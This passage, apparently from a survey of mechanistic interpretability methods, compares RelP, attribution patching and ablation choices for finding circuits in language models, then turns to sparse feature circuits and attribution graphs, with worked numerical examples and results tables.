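The coefficient is exact for a replacement by zero because it is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the current point on the curve. For a large change to another value, it is inexact but much more accurate than a gradient taken at the bottom of a dip. For a very small change, the gradient is more accurate. RelP therefore relies on the differences between matched prompts being large compared with the bends in the activation functions.

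The last row also shows that RelP gives up conservation, the main argument for LRP. The output changes by 0.750, but RelP credits the input with only 0.340. Conservation holds when we multiply each coefficient by the activation itself, i.e. when we compare with zero. Multiplying by the difference in activation between two prompts generally breaks it, so the case for RelP has to rest on experiments.

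### Eight models on one task

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built 100 pairs of prompts for the indirect object task, with the names' roles swapped between the two prompts in each pair. They ran activation patching, attribution patching and RelP on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of eight models. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the true effects, measured by activation patching, and the estimates from each of the other two methods. Each cell below gives the correlation for attribution patching first and RelP second.

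| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.753 / 0.968 | 0.979 / 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 / 0.993 | 0.671 / 0.884 | 0.961 / 0.982 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.740 / 0.853 | 0.461 / 0.965 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 / 0.967 | 0.728 / 0.898 | 0.981 / 0.986 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.695 / 0.874 | 0.879 / 0.903 |
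| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 / 0.981 | 0.684 / 0.922 | 0.933 / 0.965 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.230 / 0.549 | 0.395 / 0.569 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.391 / 0.769 | 0.942 / 0.956 |

RelP is ahead in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The improvement is largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where Nanda had found attribution patching unreliable. For attention outputs, the improvement is at most about 0.03, except in GPT-2 Large and Qwen2-7B. RelP does worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the set, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.62. That is a concern for a method meant to work at scale, although one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

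The abstract highlights the jump in Pearson correlation from 0.006 to 0.956 in GPT-2 Large, which is easy to over-read because one bad estimate can reduce a correlation to zero. Suppose five places have true effects of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a method estimates 5, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is exactly zero, even though four of the five estimates are perfect. A single bad layer could similarly produce a value like 0.006, and the first MLP layer is an obvious candidate, since attribution patching had already failed there in GPT-2 Small. Pearson correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all exactly ten times too large would still give a correlation of 1.

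These experiments did not use the attention rule. The GPT-2 and Pythia models needed only the normalisation and activation rules, and the Qwen2 and Gemma models also had the halving rule. Leaving attention weights free makes sense for this task, because holding them constant would remove from the scores the route through which the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers. But it may not suit every task. You et al. compared LRP scores for input words with the effect of removing each word, for the language model BERT on film reviews. Holding attention weights constant gave better agreement than AttnLRP, a 2024 variant that passes relevance through them, and the benefit came mainly from the middle and later layers. Rezaei Jafari et al. acknowledge that choosing rules for each architecture is work that attribution patching does not require.

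### Beyond agreement with activation patching

A high correlation with activation patching means that RelP is a good substitute for that experiment, but also that it has the same limitations. Activation patching changes one place at a time, so even a perfect approximation of it would underestimate the importance of a head that has a backup. The results would also depend on the choice of corrupted prompt, and they would not show what any component computes. A closer approximation doesn't guarantee better circuits either, since Mueller and colleagues found that exact patching of every edge sometimes produced worse circuits than the approximations did.

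A second experiment in the RelP paper tests circuits directly, using subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M (for example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have"). The circuits' units are features from sparse autoencoders. The researchers chose features using 300 examples, replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, and measured the remaining performance on 100 new examples. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps. When the units were ordinary neurons instead, RelP's circuits were more faithful. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half.

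Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, a model more than a hundred times larger, this time holding attention weights constant. A circuit of about 200 MLP neurons chosen by RelP performed almost the same on agreement as the full model. Integrated gradients needed more neurons and ten backward passes. RelP was better in almost every setting they tried, though not for sparse-autoencoder features of the residual stream. The test is not fully independent, because Arora and colleagues developed the method at the same time as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues.

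They also ran RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where its advantage disappears. In their table for Llama 3.1, RelP and plain edge attribution patching (EAP) both have an average distance of 0.08 from perfect faithfulness, although the main text describes RelP as the best-performing method. RelP did better on arithmetic and the harder science questions, EAP did better on colours and the easier science questions, and they tied on the indirect object task. The RelP figures also come from whichever variant performed best. The benchmark scores edges between whole heads and MLP layers, so RelP's advantage may be specific to finer units such as neurons.

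Li and Subramani (2026), who had no stake in either method, report more troubling results in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They extracted circuits with RelP and with EAP-IG, the version of EAP that uses integrated gradients, for six tasks on five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. On the same example, the two methods' scores for heads and MLP layers had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one. The RelP and EAP-IG circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

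Both methods found components that matter. For most tasks, zeroing a circuit hurt accuracy more than zeroing a random set of the same size and composition. But zeroing another task's circuit was almost as harmful. The difference was 0.7 percentage points for EAP-IG and a slightly better 5.4 for RelP. With individual neurons as the units, the differences rose to 29.4 and 26.8 points. The study has no exact patching results, so it doesn't show which method is more accurate. But its findings make it hard to treat either method's output as the circuit for a task.

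### Other repairs, and RelP as a first pass

RelP is one of several attempts to fix the backward pass. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) also keeps EAP's formula and modifies backpropagation, in its case to account for attention heads compensating when a single attention score changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, leave the gradient alone and add the next term of the Taylor expansion. For a change $\delta$ in an activation, the corrected estimate is

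$$\nabla m\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric $m$. In the GELU example, this gives 0.001, 0.122 and 0.488 for the three replacements. It is closer than RelP for the smallest and largest changes and less accurate for the replacement by zero. Each corrected component needs additional backward passes, so Zhang and Wang apply the correction only where the second term is large compared with the first. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that splits the change into five steps cut the error of attribution patching by up to 82%.

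They also found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch. The curvature at the patched component was almost uncorrelated with the curvature that caused the error. This may help explain why RelP works as well as it does, since RelP changes the propagation rule at every activation function and normalisation step between the component and the output. But its coefficients come from the original run alone, so they contain no information about how the network responds to a particular patch.

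Recent papers use RelP to choose what to test. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by Arora and colleagues, uses it to trace connections between neurons before automatically describing them. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses it to find neurons involved in subject-verb agreement, but calls it a "hypothesis generator" and checks the candidates by intervening on them. In 2023, Nanda had likewise recommended using attribution patching to find candidates and interventions to check them.

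## The baseline input becomes the ablation value

In the GELU example, the true effect of replacing one activation ranged from almost nothing to 0.750, depending on the replacement. Researchers measure a part's contribution by comparing the network with that part in place to the same network with a replacement, so they have to choose the replacement. Circuit researchers choose replacements for attention heads from largely the same options that attribution researchers had for pixels and words.

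### Grey squares and black images

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus used their sliding grey square to find out whether a classifier located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) writes the resulting score for patch $i$ as

$$R_i = f(x) - f\big(x\odot(1-m_i)\big)$$

where $m_i$ is 1 on the covered patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The formula sets the patch to zero, which is grey if the pixel values are centred on zero and black if they start there.

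A grey square also has edges, and a classifier may respond to those. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant from 2014 that uses random pixel values instead. Other researchers proposed using a generative model to fill the gap. The result looks more natural, but if the generative model draws another ear where the dog's ear was, the score will be close to zero even if the classifier relies heavily on ears.

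The baseline in integrated gradients involves the same choice. Each score contains the factor $(x_i - b_i)$, so with a black image as the baseline, a black pixel scores exactly zero whatever its gradients are. A classifier could recognise a black cat entirely by its fur, and the saliency map would leave the fur blank. With a white baseline, white pixels score zero instead. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares several baselines and their assumptions, and connects the choice to "missingness", the question of what it means for part of an input to be absent. Black is as much a colour as any other, and no pixel value can represent the absence of information.

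Many methods share this problem. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods by three choices: how to remove part of the input, which behaviour of the model to explain, and how to summarise each part's influence. The paper is about inputs, but activation patching fits the same description. A typical experiment removes a head's output by substituting its value from another prompt, uses a logit difference as the behaviour to explain, and reports each head's effect separately.

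### Retraining on altered images

A photograph with a third of its pixels overwritten looks unlike anything in the training set, whatever colour replaces them. If accuracy falls, the pixels may have been informative, or the classifier may just handle unfamiliar images badly. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed a test to separate these explanations, called remove and retrain (ROAR). Researchers use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every image in the dataset, overwrite the highest-ranked share with a constant, train a new classifier on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each method and share of pixels.

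The new classifier has trained on altered images, so a loss of accuracy can no longer be explained by the images being unfamiliar. A large drop therefore suggests that the ranking found informative pixels. If accuracy stays the same, the removed pixels may have been uninformative, or the remaining pixels may contain the same information. Hooker and colleagues note that when inputs are completely redundant, accuracy might not fall until all of them are removed.

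This matters for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are nearly identical. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. Removing pixels in the order given by integrated gradients had no effect on accuracy until 70% of them were gone. The best-performing methods produced smooth maps, and the researchers' own method did about as well once they smoothed its maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) calls this a blurriness bias and finds that it persists in a later version of the test.

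The test has two more problems. According to *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), the positions of the missing pixels give the new classifier extra clues. For example, a cat-shaped hole is still recognisable as a cat. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the test measures retrained models instead of the original one, so its results depend more on which pixels are informative in the dataset than on which pixels the original classifier used.

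Li and Janson explain in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) why retraining is also a poor solution for components. The closest equivalent would be dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, so that later layers learn to treat zero as a sign that a component has stopped working. But training with dropout produces a different network from the one the researcher wanted to explain. It also encourages the network to spread the same computation over many components, which makes behaviour harder to localise.

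### Six substitutes for one component

Ablation means removing a component's contribution by overwriting its activation. Suppose a component outputs 6 on the clean prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the metric is the sum of this output and the rest of the network's contribution. The component averages 5.5 over a reference set with equal numbers of clean and corrupted prompts. The table applies Li and Janson's definitions of the substitute value to the clean run.

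| Method | New value of the component | In the example | Change in the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 | −6 |
| Mean ablation | Its average over the reference set | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| Resample ablation | Its value on a random prompt from the set | 6 or 5 | 0 or −1 |
| Counterfactual ablation | Its value on the matched corrupted prompt | 5 | −1 |
| Gaussian noise | Its own value plus random noise | 6 plus noise | Varies, with an average of 0 |
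| Optimal ablation | The constant that changes the network's output least, on average | 5.5 | −0.5 |

Zero ablation makes the component look six times as important as counterfactual ablation does, because it also removes the 5 units that the component outputs on both prompts. The network may need those units, but they cannot explain why its answers to the two prompts differ. The first investment's contribution shrank for the same reason when the baseline changed from zero to a similar investor.

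The linear metric makes some methods look more alike than they are. Random noise raises a linear metric as often as it lowers it, so any average effect must come from nonlinearities later in the network. Here, the best constant equals the mean only if we measure loss as the squared change in the metric. In a real network, Li and Janson start from the mean and search for a better constant by gradient descent.

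The names also vary. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, use "resample ablation" for any replacement value taken from another prompt, including the matched corrupted prompt, as do many other circuit papers.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) puts swaps between two prompts on a single scale. A dose of $k$ moves an activation $k$ times the distance from its value on one prompt to its value on the other. In the example, a dose of ½ gives 5.5, the same as mean ablation, and a dose of 1 gives 5, the same as counterfactual ablation. Zero ablation is a dose of 6, far outside the range between the activation's values on the two prompts. The paper's experiments on the indirect object identification (IOI) task swap two name-mover heads at doses from ¼ to 4.

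### Means for the IOI circuit, samples for causal scrubbing

Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results on the IOI task. Zero is an arbitrary value for an attention head, and later layers may rely on the head's usual output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation instead, so they had to decide which prompts to average over.

Averaging over IOI prompts would remove too little information. They all repeat a name, so the average output of a duplicate-token head would still carry the information that some name had occurred twice. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three different names, known as the ABC distribution, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". They also computed a separate mean for each sentence template to keep the grammatical information constant. Their ablation thus removes the information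 that a name was repeated but keeps the information that the sentence calls for a name.

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses resampling. It treats a hypothesis about a network as a claim about which activations one can swap between inputs without changing the network's behaviour. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a unit that supposedly detects whether the input is even. If that is all it does, its activation on one even input should work just as well on another. If performance falls after the swap, the unit carries information that the hypothesis left out.

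*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists three objections to mean ablation, taken from the causal scrubbing work. Mean ablation can take a network out of its normal range in an unprincipled way, has unpredictable effects on measured performance, and removes variation that the network may depend on. For example, if a component outputs +1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, its mean is about 0, a value that later layers may never have received.

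The 2025 paper still uses mean ablation. In its early tests, even one part of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy, and the paper argues that using means loses relatively little faithfulness. It also reports that mean ablation leads to much more complete circuits than activation patching. These are reasonable practical arguments, but passing an easier test is weaker evidence for a circuit.

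Resampling always inserts a value that the component really produces, but that value may be wrong for the sentence. Miller and colleagues give an example from a task in which the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean ablation of the whole model left accuracy among the three sports at about 33%, the same as guessing. When the replacement activations came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, because those activations supplied a wrong answer as well as removing the right one.

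### Random noise or another prompt

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the important tokens, as Meng and colleagues did for causal tracing. The other replaces those tokens with similar ones, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Both alter the input, as occlusion does, but the experiment scores internal components by how much of the model's original behavior they restore.

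Zhang and Nanda restored five neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at a time on 145 pairs of factual prompts. When they corrupted the prompts with noise, the effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with the claim by Meng and colleagues that the model recalls facts in its early and middle MLP layers. The peak was barely noticeable when they replaced tokens instead. Noise gave peaks two to five times as high as token replacement, depending on how many layers they restored together.

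The two corruptions also found different heads on the IOI task. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by the probability of the right answer, token replacement found three of the four S-inhibition heads and neither of the two duplicate-token heads, while noise found two S-inhibition heads and one duplicate-token head. Noise also made another head that detects duplicates look harmful, although that head helps with the task.

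Part of the reason seems to be that noise disrupts the network as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the name-mover heads gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. After replacement, the pattern was the same but with the two names' roles reversed. After noise, the heads gave 0.26 of their attention to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the whole logit difference after replacement (1.04 of the original gap) but only about half after noise (0.49).

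Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever researchers can construct suitable pairs. They don't claim that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper peaks. Results also depended on which token they corrupted. When they changed the repeated name, they missed most of the name movers, but changing the two opening names revealed all three with almost every technique.

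Li and Janson tried a different fix for causal tracing, replacing the subject's embeddings with a fitted constant. They restored five attention layers at a time at the last token of the prompt. The best group, layers 30 to 34, recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas no group recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7%, compared with 7.0% with noise. In this case, noise had made a few important layers look weaker and many unimportant ones look slightly useful.

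### One circuit, many scores

The IOI circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference in the original test. Miller and colleagues retested it with other methods. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score, and resampling from ABC prompts instead of averaging over them lowered it. The original test also ablated the circuit's heads at every token position where the circuit did not specify them, and dropping this distinction between positions lowered the score further. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The edge-level test at specific positions, which best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed, had a median score well over 100%.

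The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Computing a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. On real IOI prompts, a few scores reached tens of thousands of per cent.

The substitute can matter so much because faithfulness is measured on a scale from the fully ablated model to the intact one, so changing the substitute changes both the bottom of the scale and the circuit's own result. If we call the component from the earlier example A and add a component B that outputs 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, the intact model's metric is 10. Under zero ablation, a circuit that contains only B has a metric of 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, so its faithfulness is 40%. With values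 from the corrupted prompt, the same circuit has a metric of 9 on a scale from 5 to 10, so its faithfulness is 80%.

Nobody independently knows the correct circuit for IOI, so Miller and colleagues turned to Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into a small transformer. One of its models computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the edge, but resampling replaces it with identical information, so the edge can be left out.

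The developers of the circuit-finding method ACDC had used this model to compare three algorithms. Their reference circuit included the edge, as zero ablation requires, but the algorithms used resampling or an approximation to it, so they appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to score edges and changed the reference to the circuit that resampling requires. All three algorithms then recovered it perfectly.

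### Different questions or a single one

Miller and colleagues conclude that the substitute is part of the definition of the task. Researchers can use zero ablation if they want the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that predicts a name will come next, or mean ablation if they want only the mechanism that selects the right name. The worked example fits this view. The −6 measures everything the component adds, the −1 measures how much of the difference between the two prompts passes through it, and the −0.5 compares the component's value on this prompt with its usual value.

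This is a good defence of using several substitutes, but it does not justify all of the variation. The IOI circuit's score also rose steadily with the number of ABC prompts used to compute the mean. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template, and it is hard to think of a research question for which averaging over seven prompts would be better than averaging over a hundred. Using noise is also hard to defend this way if the result partly reflects other components breaking down.

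Li and Janson argue that measurements of a component's importance should be based on the best performance the network could have achieved without it. They distinguish two ways a substitute value can reduce performance. Deletion removes information about the current prompt, while spoofing inserts information, which can make the network treat the prompt as a different one or combine contradictory signals. In their view, an importance score should measure deletion, and they propose optimal ablation to minimize spoofing.

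Suppose a component outputs 2 on nine prompts out of ten and 12 on the tenth, and the loss is the absolute change in the metric. The average loss is 3.0 for zero ablation and 1.8 for both mean ablation, which substitutes 3, and resampling. The best constant is 2, with an average loss of 1.0. No substitute chosen independently of the prompt can do better, because the expected loss of a random substitute is an average of the losses of different constants. Li and Janson would attribute the other 2.0 of the zero ablation loss entirely to spoofing.

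In GPT-2 small, the loss from ablating a component differed greatly between ablation methods. For the median component on the IOI task, optimal ablation caused 11% as much loss as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. It also ranked components most similarly to counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

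The choice of ablation value also changed Li and Janson's view of the hand-found IOI circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-found circuit's. Under other ablation methods, automatically found circuits with fewer edges had losses 84 to 85% lower. Li and Janson take this as a sign that spoofing had made a good circuit score worse in the older tests.

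Optimal ablation chooses its constants to minimise loss, so low loss alone is not strong evidence for the method. Li and Janson acknowledge that the constants might activate mechanisms the network doesn't normally use for the task, though they consider this unlikely when the task is complex. Their proof shows that optimal ablation best answers the question they pose, but not that this question is the right one for a researcher who wants to know where two prompts diverge.

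They do identify an important difference between pixels and components. One way to avoid unfamiliar images is to sample a plausible value for a missing pixel given its neighbours. But the other neurons in a layer usually almost determine a neuron's value, so sampling a value consistent with them would mostly return the original activation. Almost any other value would create a combination the network never produces. Staying within the normal range is therefore a much less useful rule for components than for images.

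### Results from 2025 and 2026

Sometimes the choice of ablation value makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns to continue the pattern when it sees examples of addition in which every answer is one too high. Ablating certain heads made it return to ordinary addition. Accuracy on the shifted task fell to 0% and accuracy on ordinary addition rose to 100%, whether the study used zero ablation, mean ablation or a substitute chosen for each prompt. The results were the same because these heads have such a specific and decisive function.

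Backup heads are a harder case. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify them in the IOI circuit by ranking each head on the effect of ablating it alone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the rankings scored 0.60 with zero ablation, 0.69 with resampling, 0.70 with Gaussian noise and 0.75 with mean ablation. The paper's own method, which accounts for heads that compensate for one another, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four ablation methods. Much of the apparent sensitivity to the ablation value may therefore come from testing components one at a time.

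*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that faithfulness varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a comparison set of heads had high faithfulness when the researchers kept it and zeroed the other heads, but removing it did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that zeroing the other heads may have helped by removing interference.

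*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examined whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness is the better of two circuits of the same size, found by the same method. Sometimes it was the worse one, and the study reports these misrankings separately for resampling, mean and zero ablation. In one group of misranked pairs under zero ablation, the circuit with the higher faithfulness performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse on new examples.

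Researchers have not settled on one ablation value. Arora and colleagues use means, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses resampling. Li and Subramani use zero ablation for their main experiments, but they call zero an arbitrary value and repeat the experiments with means. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites Miller and colleagues and checks how much its measured effects change with the intervention, without assuming that all interventions will reveal the same circuit.

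### Who cited the earlier debate

Li and Janson give the fullest account of where these substitutes came from. They say attribution researchers introduced many of them before anyone applied them to components, and they list earlier uses of zeros, means, noise and resampling for inputs. They count Zeiler and Fergus's grey square as mean ablation, and trace an early form of resampling to Sobol's 1993 work on sensitivity analysis. They also cite the benchmark by Hooker and colleagues on unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and Nanda cite the same benchmark and two later papers, and note that their own concern about noise had already come up in work on input attribution.

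Other circuit researchers seem to have found the problem independently. Wang and colleagues cite a bias correction in a 2022 project by Nanda and Lieberum as the precedent for mean ablation. Miller and colleagues found that a score depends on the reference value, as attribution researchers had already found for images, but they cite none of the work on input baselines or remove and retrain. They do cite Zhang and Nanda, who refer to that earlier debate.

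## Attribution between learned features: sparse feature circuits and attribution graphs

A better formula or ablation value is of limited use if the component it scores does several unrelated things. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of such neurons from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. One seems to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and also to capital letters or numbers. The other is positive on tokens that start with a capital letter and negative on many other tokens with no obvious theme. A gradient can score either neuron accurately, but a researcher learns very little from the score. Olah and colleagues objected to pixels as a unit of attribution on similar grounds in 2018. Circuit researchers again changed the unit, this time from neurons to learned features, and kept most of the arithmetic.

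### Learned features

If a network represents more features than it has neurons, each feature has to be a direction that involves several neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i\,v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active that feature is, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the error, i.e. whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalises both the error and the total activity of the features, so most $f_i$ end up at or near zero on any given token. Suppose two neurons have the values 3.1 and 4.0, and one of the learned directions is (0.6, 0.8). With an activity of 5, that feature accounts for (3, 4) and leaves an error of (0.1, 0). Two neurons are active, but only one feature is.

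Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, each with 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. They then asked people to rate how interpretable individual neurons and features were, from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6 and random features 52.8. Among those with the largest effects in an experiment on gender bias, neurons averaged 36.0 and features 81.5. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might find the features harder to interpret.

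The learned feature, as a unit of analysis, came from outside attribution research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces sparse autoencoders to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, citing papers from as early as 1996.

An autoencoder describes the activation at one place in the network. Explaining how a feature in one layer produces a feature in the next still requires tracing its effect through the nonlinear MLP layer between them. A transcoder avoids this by learning to predict the MLP layer's output from its input as a sum of a few features, which can then replace the layer's neurons.

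### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues wanted circuits whose nodes are features. They write each activation as the sum above, which leaves the model's output unchanged, and treat every $f_i$ and every error as a separate part of the computation. By the chain rule, the gradient of the metric $m$ with respect to a feature is the ordinary gradient taken along that feature's direction, so attribution patching gives

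$$\text{score}_i = (f_i^{\text{corr}} - f_i^{\text{clean}})\,(\nabla_x m\cdot v_i)$$

If the feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) falls from 5 to 1 and the gradient is (0.2, 0.1), the slope along the feature is 0.2 and the estimated effect is −0.8.

The error $\varepsilon$ is the part of the activation that the features don't reconstruct. If the code let it vary with the features, an opposite change in the error would cancel any change in a feature, and every feature would get a gradient of exactly zero. Marks and colleagues prevent this by holding the error constant when they compute the features' gradients.

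"Sparse Feature Circuits" compares its estimates with exact patching on 30 inputs. Attribution patching was mostly accurate but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where Nanda had also found it unreliable. The paper therefore uses integrated gradients with ten steps, citing the 2017 paper that introduced the method. When there is no matched prompt, it measures the effect of setting a feature to zero.

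Edge weights use the same approximation, but subtract any effect that passes through other nodes in the circuit. Suppose raising feature $u$ by 1 raises a later feature $d$ by 0.8, and 0.3 of that 0.8 increase passes through an MLP feature that is already a node in the circuit. The direct edge from $u$ to $d$ then has a weight of 0.5.

Marks and colleagues had found the same gap in size before the RelP paper reported it. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 feature nodes explained more of the behaviour than 1,500 neurons. Destroying the behaviour took the removal of only a few feature nodes, compared with hundreds of neurons. These counts make the feature circuits look somewhat smaller than they are, because each error node is a whole vector that nobody can interpret but counts as one node. The circuits performed much worse without the residual stream's error nodes. They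 were also scored only from layer 2 onwards, because features in earlier layers respond to specific words and the test sentences contained different ones.

They then labelled one circuit by hand, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb that follows has to agree with "athlete". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect the start of the relative clause. Attention carries the subject's number to the end of the clause, where further features promote the matching verb form. The circuit for prepositional phrases ("The secretaries near the cars") shares over 85% of these features. To keep the labelling manageable, the researchers had set a high threshold, which left 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21, so the labelled circuit covers about a fifth of the behaviour.

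### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

In a practical test from the same paper, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The training data included only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could fit it using either gender or profession. They computed a circuit of 67 features for the classifier's decisions, read through the features, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, such as one that responds to female-related words in biographies of women. They set those 55 to zero and kept the rest, including one for words like "nurse" and "RN".

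The table gives accuracy on data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. An ideal classifier would score 50% on gender. The last column is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
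| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Removing features by judgement and retraining worked almost as well as training on balanced data, without any balanced labels. Marks and colleagues gave up on doing the same with neurons because they couldn't tell what the neurons did. Even when they used gender labels to choose which neurons to remove, the result was much worse. The scoring method is essentially the same for both, so most of the difference presumably comes from using features rather than neurons.

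This is some of the better evidence that feature circuits are useful, although the test favoured the method. The researchers had built the gender cue into the data, so they knew what to look for. Noticing an unexpected cue among 67 features, or among thousands, is harder.

### Replacing the MLP layers

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) made attribution exact by changing the model it is applied to. Their group at Anthropic, which includes Olah, trained cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

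Substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers gives a "replacement model". For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest ones. A model that disagrees with the original this often is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a "local" replacement model for each prompt. They add the transcoder's errors back in as constants and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from the original run.

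All activations and outputs then match the original model's exactly. But they match by construction, so, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show that the two models work in the same way.

Ali and colleagues had introduced the rule of freezing these quantities for relevance propagation in 2022. Ameisen and colleagues describe frozen attention as a standard approach and cite 2021 work by Elhage and colleagues on attention-only models, so circuit researchers had their own precedent for it.

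### An edge is an activation times a weight

With everything else frozen, the input to each feature is a plain sum over earlier nodes. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the effective weight, which adds up every linear route from the source to the target through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. It is also the derivative of the target's input with respect to $a_s$, so an edge is gradient times input with a baseline of zero.

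Suppose a target feature has an input of 3.0:

| Source | Activation × weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Feature B | 1 × 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Error node | constant | 0.3 |
| Bias | constant | 0.2 |
| Total | | 3.0 |

The formulas in *Circuit Tracing* have no bias term. If a transcoder has one, the sum must include it, or the edges will not add up to the total.

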